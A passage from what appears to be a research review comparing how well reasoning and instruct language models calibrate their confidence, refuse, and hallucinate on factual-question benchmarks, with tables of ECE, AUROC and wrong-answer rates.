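When models stated their confidence as a number instead of a class, almost all of R1-Distill's advantage in ECE disappeared. Results for the other model families were mixed. On TriviaQA, reasoning lowered ECE by 2 points for GLM, 3 for EXAONE and 7 for Qwen3. On NonambigQA, it lowered ECE by 3 points for EXAONE, made no difference for Qwen3, and raised it by 9 points for GLM.

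Both models reported lower confidence when they used classes instead of numbers, but R1-Distill's confidence fell about twice as much. On NonambigQA, its estimated average fell from 0.86 with numbers to 0.69 with classes, while Qwen2.5's fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The top class counts as 95%, so a model can't state 100%, but this explains at most 5 points of either drop. The list of low-confidence options may have prompted R1-Distill to consider them.

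The form of the answer also explains why R1-Distill appeared more confident on the far harder SimpleQA (about 0.78) than on NonambigQA (about 0.69). It chose from classes on NonambigQA but gave numbers on SimpleQA. When it gave numbers on both tests, its confidence was higher on NonambigQA, as expected (0.86 versus 0.78). Qwen2.5, the instruct model, seems to have lowered its confidence more on hard questions. Its estimated confidence was 0.90 on NonambigQA and about 0.77 on the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that both models answered, compared with about 0.82 for R1-Distill on those same questions. This would explain why Qwen2.5 has the lower ECE on hard questions, although the two studies' wording also differed in other ways.

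The prompt had a large effect on DeepSeek-R1 as well. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence together with the answer, R1's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.324, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3. When they asked for confidence in a second turn, R1's ECE rose to 0.551 and V3's was 0.500. This change reversed their best example of a calibration gain on hard factual questions. The second turn also widened the gap between the 32B models, with an ECE of 0.725 for R1-Distill and 0.506 for Qwen2.5.

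Prompts don't fully explain the level of confidence. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning raised ECE, while Yoon and colleagues found that it lowered ECE in both of their alternative formats, from 0.238 to 0.169 with numbers and from 0.169 to 0.079 with the class names alone. Accuracy was also about 10 to 17 points higher in Yoon and colleagues' tests, so the two groups probably used different questions or graded the answers differently.

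### An added step of reasoning about confidence

Yoon and colleagues told every model to reason about its confidence before stating it. R1-Distill, Skywork and GLM-Z1 rarely did so. The researchers let these three finish their reasoning traces, then inserted the start of a self-assessment for them to continue: "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process". Zeng and colleagues did nothing like this.

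To measure the step's effect, Yoon and colleagues removed it from R1-Distill's traces. Most of the gain in ECE remained, with scores of 0.063 on TriviaQA and 0.187 on NonambigQA, still well below the instruct model's 0.129 and 0.297. But AUROC fell to 0.763 and 0.718, about the same as the instruct model's 0.769 and 0.720. For this model, with the ten classes, the improvement in ranking depended on the added step.

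That improvement of 0.013 in AUROC on TriviaQA was smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02 that the researchers found when they resampled the questions five times. They had also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. With random sampling, which developers recommend for reasoning models and which Zeng and colleagues used, R1-Distill's AUROC was 0.767 and 0.716, again no better than the instruct model's.

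The extra round of generation is not an unfair advantage in itself. When Yoon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 a separate turn to assess its confidence, the model's AUROC fell to 0.714 on TriviaQA and 0.658 on NonambigQA. EXAONE-Deep ranked its answers better than its instruct counterpart even without the inserted text. When models stated their confidence as a number, reasoning improved AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. These gains are much too large to be resampling noise, but the researchers didn't report how much of them would remain without the added step.

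### Model size and skipped questions

Model size can't explain the conflict, because both studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, but it may affect how much reasoning helps. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration gap between reasoning and instruct models on NonambigQA was wider for larger models. In the other study, only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved on its instruct counterpart.

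Scoring only attempted questions may make Qwen2.5-32B look better calibrated than it is, because it declined to answer far more often than R1-Distill in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. But R1-Distill's ECE was still 5 points higher on the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that both models answered, so the scoring method doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Longer reasoning

Another way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to vary its length within one model. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They either prevented it from reasoning or made it continue by adding the word "Wait" until it had used a set number of tokens. On fact-retrieval questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU (a broad exam, here without its answer options), about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

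This is a large improvement in ranking, but it overstates the advantage over an ordinary instruct model. Reasoning models aren't trained to answer with their reasoning cut off. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA, well below Qwen2.5's 0.769, so some of the gain only closes that gap. The sample was also small, at 270 questions including the math ones.

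Further reasoning seems to help less, and it can raise confidence too much. Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, and calibration didn't reliably improve. Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy.

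The study also included questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort, so more reasoning made the models surer of wrong answers. This doesn't show that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because confidence in right answers may also have risen, and the study didn't measure AUROC.

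Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before rating the answer. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude became more overconfident. A prompt that asked only for a rating raised the average ECE on SimpleQA.

More thinking often fails to produce more correct answers to factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied the length of reasoning on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently became more accurate with longer reasoning, but its rate of wrong answers also rose, as did GPT-5-mini's. If longer reasoning also raises confidence on these questions, calibration will usually get worse.

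*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different task. Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports label many statements with the experts' confidence, from "low" to "very high". The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them with thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a short budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The guesses were 6% too high on average without reasoning and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. On labels for cancer hazards, the average overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

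The model guessed how confident the experts were, but never stated how likely its guess was to be right. The study therefore didn't measure calibration in the same sense as the other studies, although its title calls the result a failure of confidence calibration. A model could overrate the evidence for a climate claim and still assign that guess a low probability of being right. The result does show that longer reasoning can push a model's judgements towards certainty when it has no new information.

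### Comparisons of commercial models

Wei and colleagues made the earliest comparison in the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA. They tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The reasoning model got 42.7% of all questions right, and GPT-4o got 38.2%. Of the questions each model attempted, o1-preview got 47.0% right and GPT-4o got 38.0%. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and checked whether a model's most frequent answer was right about as often as it appeared. The match was closest for o1-preview. When asked to state their confidence, all the models tested overstated it.

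This is weak evidence that reasoning improves calibration. The question writers selected questions on which OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, made mistakes, so GPT-4o probably looks less accurate and more overconfident than it would on a neutral set. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how else the two models differ.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested much newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 math questions from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Each model estimated its chance of solving the problem, tried to solve it, and then rated its answer. The study didn't compare the models with and without reasoning.

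| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | math | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | math | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

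Both models were better calibrated on trivia than on math or logic as measured by ECE, although Claude's margin over math is within the error bars. However, their AUROC after answering was clearly worse on trivia than on math. Their average confidence was therefore more accurate on trivia, but it was harder to tell from their confidence which answers were wrong. Producing an answer barely improved ECE on trivia and raised AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.05.

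The high errors on math and logic may be partly due to the study's 450-token limit on responses. That limit is very short for a multi-step problem, and a model that runs out of space will often get the answer wrong.

The same study found much worse calibration on obscure facts. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events. On these questions, GPT-5.4's confidence after answering had an ECE of 0.287 and an AUROC of 0.579, and Claude's had 0.255 and 0.616. Translating TriviaQA into Marathi changed ECE far less, so the language was probably not the main cause. Both ECE and AUROC got worse as the facts became more obscure, which matches the difference between TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

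### Level and ranking on factual questions

The evidence on confidence levels doesn't support a general claim that reasoning models state more accurate confidence about facts. At 32B, reasoning lowered confidence substantially when models chose from named confidence classes, but much less when they gave a number. Even R1's lower ECE on SimpleQA depended on when it had to state its confidence. If changing the prompt can remove a gain, the gain probably reflects a change in how the model reports confidence rather than a better estimate of how often it is right.

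The evidence on ranking is more favorable, at least for common facts. When they stated their confidence as numbers, reasoning models in all four families ranked their answers better on both TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Accuracy barely rose or fell, so it can't explain the gains. On SimpleQA, the same kind of comparison showed no gain at 32B and a gain of only 0.01 for R1.

The results only loosely fit the idea that difficulty explains that contrast. If reasoning helped less as questions became harder, the gain in AUROC should have been smaller on NonambigQA, where the models got about half the questions right, than on TriviaQA, where they got about three quarters right. It averaged 0.10 on NonambigQA and 0.09 on TriviaQA. Either the benefit disappears at some level of difficulty between questions that models get right half the time and questions they almost always get wrong, or much of the benefit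 came from the added step of reasoning about confidence. Running R1-Distill on SimpleQA with and without that step would distinguish between these explanations, but neither group tried its prompt on the other's questions.

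## Fewer refusals and more wrong answers on factual questions

A model can also express low confidence by declining to answer, but most of the calibration scores above leave out refusals. Several reasoning models decline far less often than comparable earlier models, so they can give more wrong answers, or "hallucinate" more, even if their factual knowledge is no worse.

A model may refuse less often because it is willing to answer at lower confidence than before, or because it has become more confident in wrong answers. Only the second means that its judgement of what it knows has got worse, and refusal counts alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

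### Two hallucination rates

Two different figures go by the name "hallucination rate". Suppose a model gets C of N questions right and W wrong, and declines the rest. One rate divides the wrong answers by all questions, and the other divides them by the questions the model didn't get right:

$$H_{\text{all}} = \frac{W}{N} \qquad\qquad H_{\text{missed}} = \frac{W}{N - C}$$

The wrong-answer rate over all questions is the chance that a user gets a wrong answer, while the rate over missed questions is how often the model answers instead of refusing when it doesn't have the right answer. Some tests also report a net score, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

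Here are three models on the same 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of missed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% | +20 |
| The same model, guessing | 44 | 56 | 0 | 56% | 100% | −12 |
| More knowledgeable | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 75% | +65 |

When the cautious model starts guessing, it gets 4 of its 40 extra attempts right. Its wrong answers nearly triple, although its knowledge is unchanged. The other pair also ranks differently under the two rates. The more knowledgeable model gives fewer wrong answers than the cautious one, but it answers instead of declining on three quarters of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with a third for the cautious model.

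### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

The best-known example comes from a developer's own figures. OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a document describing safety tests, with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It compared them with the earlier reasoning model o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI didn't spell out the denominators, but accuracy and hallucination rate never add up to more than 1, so both are probably shares of all questions. On that reading, the remainder is refusals:

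| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, and also more right ones. The share of questions it attempted was 29 percentage points higher, with right answers accounting for 12 points of the increase and wrong answers for 17. OpenAI likewise attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall, but did not know why it does so and said more research was needed. It attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

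OpenAI called the effect on SimpleQA minor. But o1 declined only 9% of those questions and o3 declined none, so refusals fell as far as they could.

Whether o3 is the worse model here depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, o3's net score on PersonQA is 26 and o1's is 31, because o3's extra attempts were right less than half the time. A user who can easily check the answers might still prefer o3.

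Refusals can also fall when stated confidence falls. o3 stated much lower confidence than o1 on Humanity's Last Exam but declined far fewer questions on PersonQA. The tests differ, but a general drop in confidence should have led o3 to decline more PersonQA questions.

### Refusals in open models

Zeng and colleagues counted the "not attempted" responses to SimpleQA and FreshQA together:

| Size | Instruct | Distilled | With reinforcement learning |
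|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 (V3) | – | 81 (R1) |

On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 3.7% right and Skywork 3.2%. The distilled model declined only 76 questions, so it must have answered at least 2,416 of the 2,492 that Qwen2.5-32B declined, adding about 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. The 14B models scored lower, at 2.4% and 2.8%. R1 was right on 11.4% of the questions that V3 declined, or roughly 50 questions.

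Qwen2.5's refusals were quite well placed, since the distilled model was right nearly five times as often on the questions Qwen2.5 answered as on those it refused. Greater willingness to guess can't fully explain why the distilled model answered the refused questions. Its estimated confidence on them was still about 75%, and a model that was only guessing would have stated a much lower figure. R1's estimated confidence on the questions V3 declined was about 49%, which seems to reflect doubt about the answers.

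Two features of the comparison make it weaker evidence against reasoning itself. First, the prompt asked for a "best guess", so declining to answer went against the instruction, and some of the gap may reflect how strictly each model followed it. Second, the distilled models started from Qwen2.5's base versions and never went through the alignment training of the instruct versions. They may never have learned to decline, rather than losing that behavior by learning to reason.

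Reasoning models did not always decline fewer questions. Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first reasoning model had a higher "not attempted" rate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o. The reasoning model's published scores imply that it declined about 9% of the questions.

### More reasoning by the same model

Comparing one model with itself at different amounts of reasoning avoids differences in training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, by Zhao and colleagues, did this for 14 models. It used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflect what people search for ("highest hockey stadium in india"), and 824 from FRAMES, which require combining facts, such as naming the Pink Floyd album that came out the year Picasso died. The researchers instructed most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't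 know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of questions when given it. They measured wrong answers as a share of all questions.

Going from low to high reasoning effort on SimpleQA raised the share of wrong answers by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Accuracy did not consistently improve. If gpt-oss-20b's accuracy stayed level, its refusals must have fallen by about 25 points.

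Zhao and colleagues also compared responses to individual questions across effort levels. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b newly got wrong at high effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort. This is weaker evidence than the 25-point rise that effort made the model answer more. A question that becomes a new wrong answer must earlier have been either declined or answered correctly, and a small model answers few SimpleQA questions correctly. Most of its new errors would therefore come from declined questions even if its responses had changed at random.

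Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers and refused more often. Grok-3 mini's wrong answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8.0 on FACTS Parametric at higher effort, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA. Neither model gave many more right answers. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it declined 93.1% and answered only 6.9% correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became refusals. Longer reasoning therefore changes how often a model answers, but whether it answers more or less often depends on the model.

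#### Confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues propose that the models that answered more did so through something like confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. A model tentatively names an answer, generates details that seem to support it, and then treats those details as evidence. In one gpt-oss-20b trace about when an AI association had honoured a researcher, the low-effort run considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. The high-effort run began with "maybe in 2005" and mentioned checking the researcher's CV and a list on the association's website, though it could open neither. It concluded, incorrectly, "I am fairly sure it's 2005".

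The researchers also measured where in the trace the final wrong answer first appeared. From low to high effort, that point moved from 45.7% to 17.2% of the way through on SimpleQA, and from 68.2% to 26.3% on FRAMES. They interpret this as wrong answers appearing earlier, which is true relative to trace length, but gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than eight times as long at high effort. If the traces that ended in wrong answers grew by about the same factor, the answer first appeared roughly three times as many tokens into the SimpleQA traces, so the model didn't commit to it sooner. At high effort, the model spent a larger share of its reasoning on an answer it had already produced, and that answer kept recurring.

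That fits the confirmation-bias account but does not prove it. Repetition may raise the model's confidence, or the model may repeat an answer because it is already confident. Deleting the invented support and letting the model continue would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not try this.

Some of the change occurred simply because the model had more room to finish its reasoning. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out while still trying to recall the answer, then said it didn't know. When asked for the amount of a particular jail bond in 2006, it declined to answer at 256 tokens and gave a confident wrong figure at 512. Refusals caused by running out of tokens are weak evidence of how well a model can judge what it knows.

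Sampling separate answers had the opposite effect from extending a single trace. When the researchers took the majority answer from 15 attempts, wrong answers fell for all five models tested this way, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On SimpleQA, 73.9% of the errors that disappeared for GPT-5 mini became refusals, as did 92.6% for the distilled model. Disagreement between a model's attempts is thus a usable sign that it lacks the knowledge to answer. A single long trace may not show this disagreement, because the model can keep to one answer throughout.

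#### A limit on accuracy

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more reasoning can't rescue these attempts. Take a fact that nothing else predicts, such as an obscure person's birthday, with m equally likely answers. Reasoning only processes what the trained model already contains, so it can't add information about the fact. If I is the information (in the sense of information theory) that the model holds about the answer, then

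$$\Pr(\text{not right}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that left no trace in the model, I is zero and m is 365, so accuracy can't exceed 12%. This limit is loose, since blind guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. Even so, a model that attempts 90% of such questions must give wrong answers to at least 78% of all of them, and that minimum rises with each further attempt.

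The theorem concerns accuracy and doesn't predict whether a model will attempt more questions. It also doesn't establish how many stored facts a model fails to retrieve without thinking, which the next section covers. Longer reasoning improves accuracy and reduces wrong answers when the model can find new information. On a set of hard browsing questions, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

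#### Reasoning switched on and off

Adding more reasoning is a different change from switching it on at all. Zhao and colleagues compared six models on SimpleQA with no reasoning tokens and with a modest amount of thinking. The shares of declined questions below are what remains after right and wrong answers:

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
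| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

Reasoning reduced wrong answers in four of the six models. The two Qwen3 models show the effect most clearly, because their accuracy hardly changed while they declined far more of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. Reasoning had the opposite effect in the Qwen2.5 family, where the reasoning versions almost never declined. The prompts probably explain part of the difference, since one study asked for a best guess and the other for an answer only when sure. When the researchers dropped the instruction to decline, Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode got more than 90% of the questions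 wrong. So how often a small reasoning model declines can depend heavily on whether the prompt allows it to.

Prompts alone can't explain the change, because GPT-5 mini had no such instruction in either mode and still went from declining almost no questions to declining 37%. The Claude comparison is harder to interpret because the prompt for its thinking mode also included an instruction to use its whole token budget.

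GPT-5's results on FRAMES show that a hallucination rate can be very misleading on its own. With thinking, the share of wrong answers rose from 10.4% to 15.4%, but accuracy also rose from 14.6% to 64.9% and refusals fell from 75% to about 20%. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions the model got wrong or refused, rose from 12% to 44%, though few users would prefer the model without thinking.

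### Questions with no answer

Refusals are easier to judge on questions that have no answer, because declining is always correct, whereas a model that refuses a SimpleQA question might have answered it correctly. AbstentionBench (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers many kinds of unanswerable question and finds that fine-tuning models to reason makes them worse at abstaining.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about such a thing counts as a hallucination. These are the rates for invented names of events, places and works, depending on the question:

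| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |

gpt-oss-20b almost never claimed outright that an invented thing existed, yet at low effort it gave a location for 80% of them. It had enough information to reject the name, but used it only when the question raised the issue. This gap between what a model can judge and what it acts on is hard to explain as simple ignorance.

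Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones, but their comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has no 32B instruct counterpart in the test, and size matters, since Qwen3's hallucination rate on "where" questions rose from 19% at 8B to 43% at 32B. Gemma 3, which isn't among their reasoning models, did worst on most questions. The instruct models that declined most often to answer about invented names also tended to decline more often about real, common ones, so part of their advantage is general caution.

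Jung and Gonen found that gpt-oss-20b invented less at medium effort than at low effort on every type of question, whereas on SimpleQA the same model gave many more wrong answers at high effort than at low. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Jung and Gonen compared low with medium effort and scored only responses that reached a final answer, while many of the longer traces ran past the token limit. If those were the cases where the model kept searching for something that didn't exist, excluding them would make medium effort look better than it was. The questions also differ. More reasoning may help a model notice that a name is unfamiliar, but not that a date it has proposed for a real event is wrong.

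### Where leading models stand in late 2026

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include partial answers and refusals.

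The pattern seen in spring 2025 was also clear that November, when Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025). All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate, but their hallucination rates were more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was below 30%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both had hallucination rates of 48%.

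Hallucination rates then fell at Google and rose at Anthropic. Google cut its rate by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The change from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was similar to the change from o1 to o3, but smaller. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's net score is 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but that it answers more often when uncertain and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

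OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly guessed rather than declining when it didn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis listed it as the most accurate model of its time, at 57%, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives its net score as 20. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 37%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Another reasoning model, Grok 4.20, had the lowest such rate on the same version of the test, at 17%.

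In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that omits questions most models had come to answer correctly, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is very low for a hard test, but to about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The second rate was 55% for its predecessor, Fable 5, on the older, easier version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Anthropic's models have learned many more facts since then, but they still answer more than half the time when they don't know the answer.

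Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. A low rate alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that declined every question would score zero, and the third-lowest rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Google's models lose some accuracy by being cautious. Argon's net score isn't among the top three, so it is at most 64, which, with a 4% rate, means its accuracy is at most about 66%. But it answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Argon does better on both hallucination rates, while Fable 5.2 gives more right answers.

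More effort no longer seems to add wrong answers at the highest effort settings. Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% at "high" to 79% at "max", and its net score rises from 64 to 67, so wrong answers stay at 12% or 13%. In 2025, more effort raised GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA by about 9 percentage points, with little gain in accuracy. The comparison is limited because these Fable 5.2 settings all involve a lot of reasoning, and because its scores include a fallback that can pass questions to another model. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of questions.

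The 2025 pattern of fewer refusals and more wrong answers therefore no longer describes leading reasoning models as a group. Some still guess on most questions they can't answer correctly, while others rarely do. Because these models all reason at length yet differ this much, the tendency to guess is more likely to come from how each developer trains its models to use their uncertainty than from reasoning itself.

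## What reasoning can and cannot check when an answer is recalled

Calibration gains on math might not carry over to facts because derived answers are easier to check than recalled ones. A model that makes an algebra slip can solve the equation again by another method, and it is unlikely to get the same wrong number. A model that tries twice to remember a date uses the same memory, so it can easily repeat the same wrong date.

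The evidence only partly supports this asymmetry. Models can reject some wrong facts, and reasoning helps them recall facts they would otherwise miss. But a model can also invent details that seem to support a wrong answer, and without a search tool it has little to check them against.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right before a check. Right answers always pass the check, and it catches a share d of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is right once it has passed is

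$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that redoing a derivation catches 80% of errors and trying to remember a fact again catches 10%. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, passing the math check raises that chance to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%, while passing the memory check raises it only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53%.

The checks also differ in how much they improve ranking. If the model gives higher confidence to answers that pass, every right answer ranks above the wrong ones that fail and ties with the wrong ones that pass. AUROC is then (1 + d)/2, which is 0.90 for the math check and 0.55 for the memory check.

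The assumption that right answers always pass favors both checks. If the memory check also rejected 10% of right answers, right and wrong answers would pass equally often, and an answer that passed would still have a 50% probability of being right.

Repeating the check widens the difference between derivation and recall. A second, independent derivation that also catches 80% of errors would raise the probability that the answer is correct from 83% to 96%. A third attempt to remember will mostly repeat whatever the second produced, so the probability stays near 53%. A model could still become much more confident, reaching 89% if it treated each of three recollections as an independent check that catches half of all errors.

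How much a model can check a recalled answer depends on which related facts it can also recall and how closely they constrain the answer. For example, the release date of *Cry Pretty* rules out any earlier date for its gold certification, so a model that recalls it can reject some wrong answers, but it can't use the release date to choose between two dates a week apart in the following month.

### Recognizing right and wrong answers

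Models can often judge a proposed fact better than they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

If those rates held for the model's own answers, accepting an answer would raise its probability of being right from 50% to 87%. That is better than the illustrative math check, but the rates probably don't hold. The researchers made the wrong scores by altering right ones, whereas a model's own wrong answer comes from the same memory the model would use to check it.

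Another of their tests suggests that plausible errors are harder to catch. They asked models whether a song had held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random top-ten song. The difference was largest for songs from one week earlier or later.

Davidson and colleagues also studied how the gap between judging and producing facts arises. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge statements of a fact before they could produce it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than judgement. So a model can sometimes answer a yes-or-no question correctly about a fact it can't produce in response to an open question.

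More reasoning effort didn't make GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 models better at judging facts overall. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements, so it worked poorly as a check.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers to each question from a model, had the same model score them, and measured how much accuracy improved when they kept only the high-scoring answers. Larger models gained from this filtering on two sets of math problems, while most models gained nothing on information-retrieval tasks. This result is close to the proposed asymmetry, but the models were base models from 2024 or earlier, without training in long reasoning.

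### What happens when researchers edit the trace

A reasoning trace can check a recalled answer against other recalled facts, though the check is imperfect. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. The trace mentions Solon but links him to a council of 400, then rules out Pericles because the council already existed in his time. The model's confidence in the right answer, Cleisthenes, dips when the trace brings up Pericles and recovers when it rules him out.

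To find out which parts of the trace matter, the researchers edited the model's traces and had it answer again from the edited versions. The first version left out the added step of reasoning about confidence. GPT-4.1 then rewrote what remained in two ways, one that removed hedges such as "I think" and one that kept only the material directly supporting the final answer. One original trace considered Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before deciding that the Order of the Elephant is Danish, while the shortened version mentioned only Denmark.

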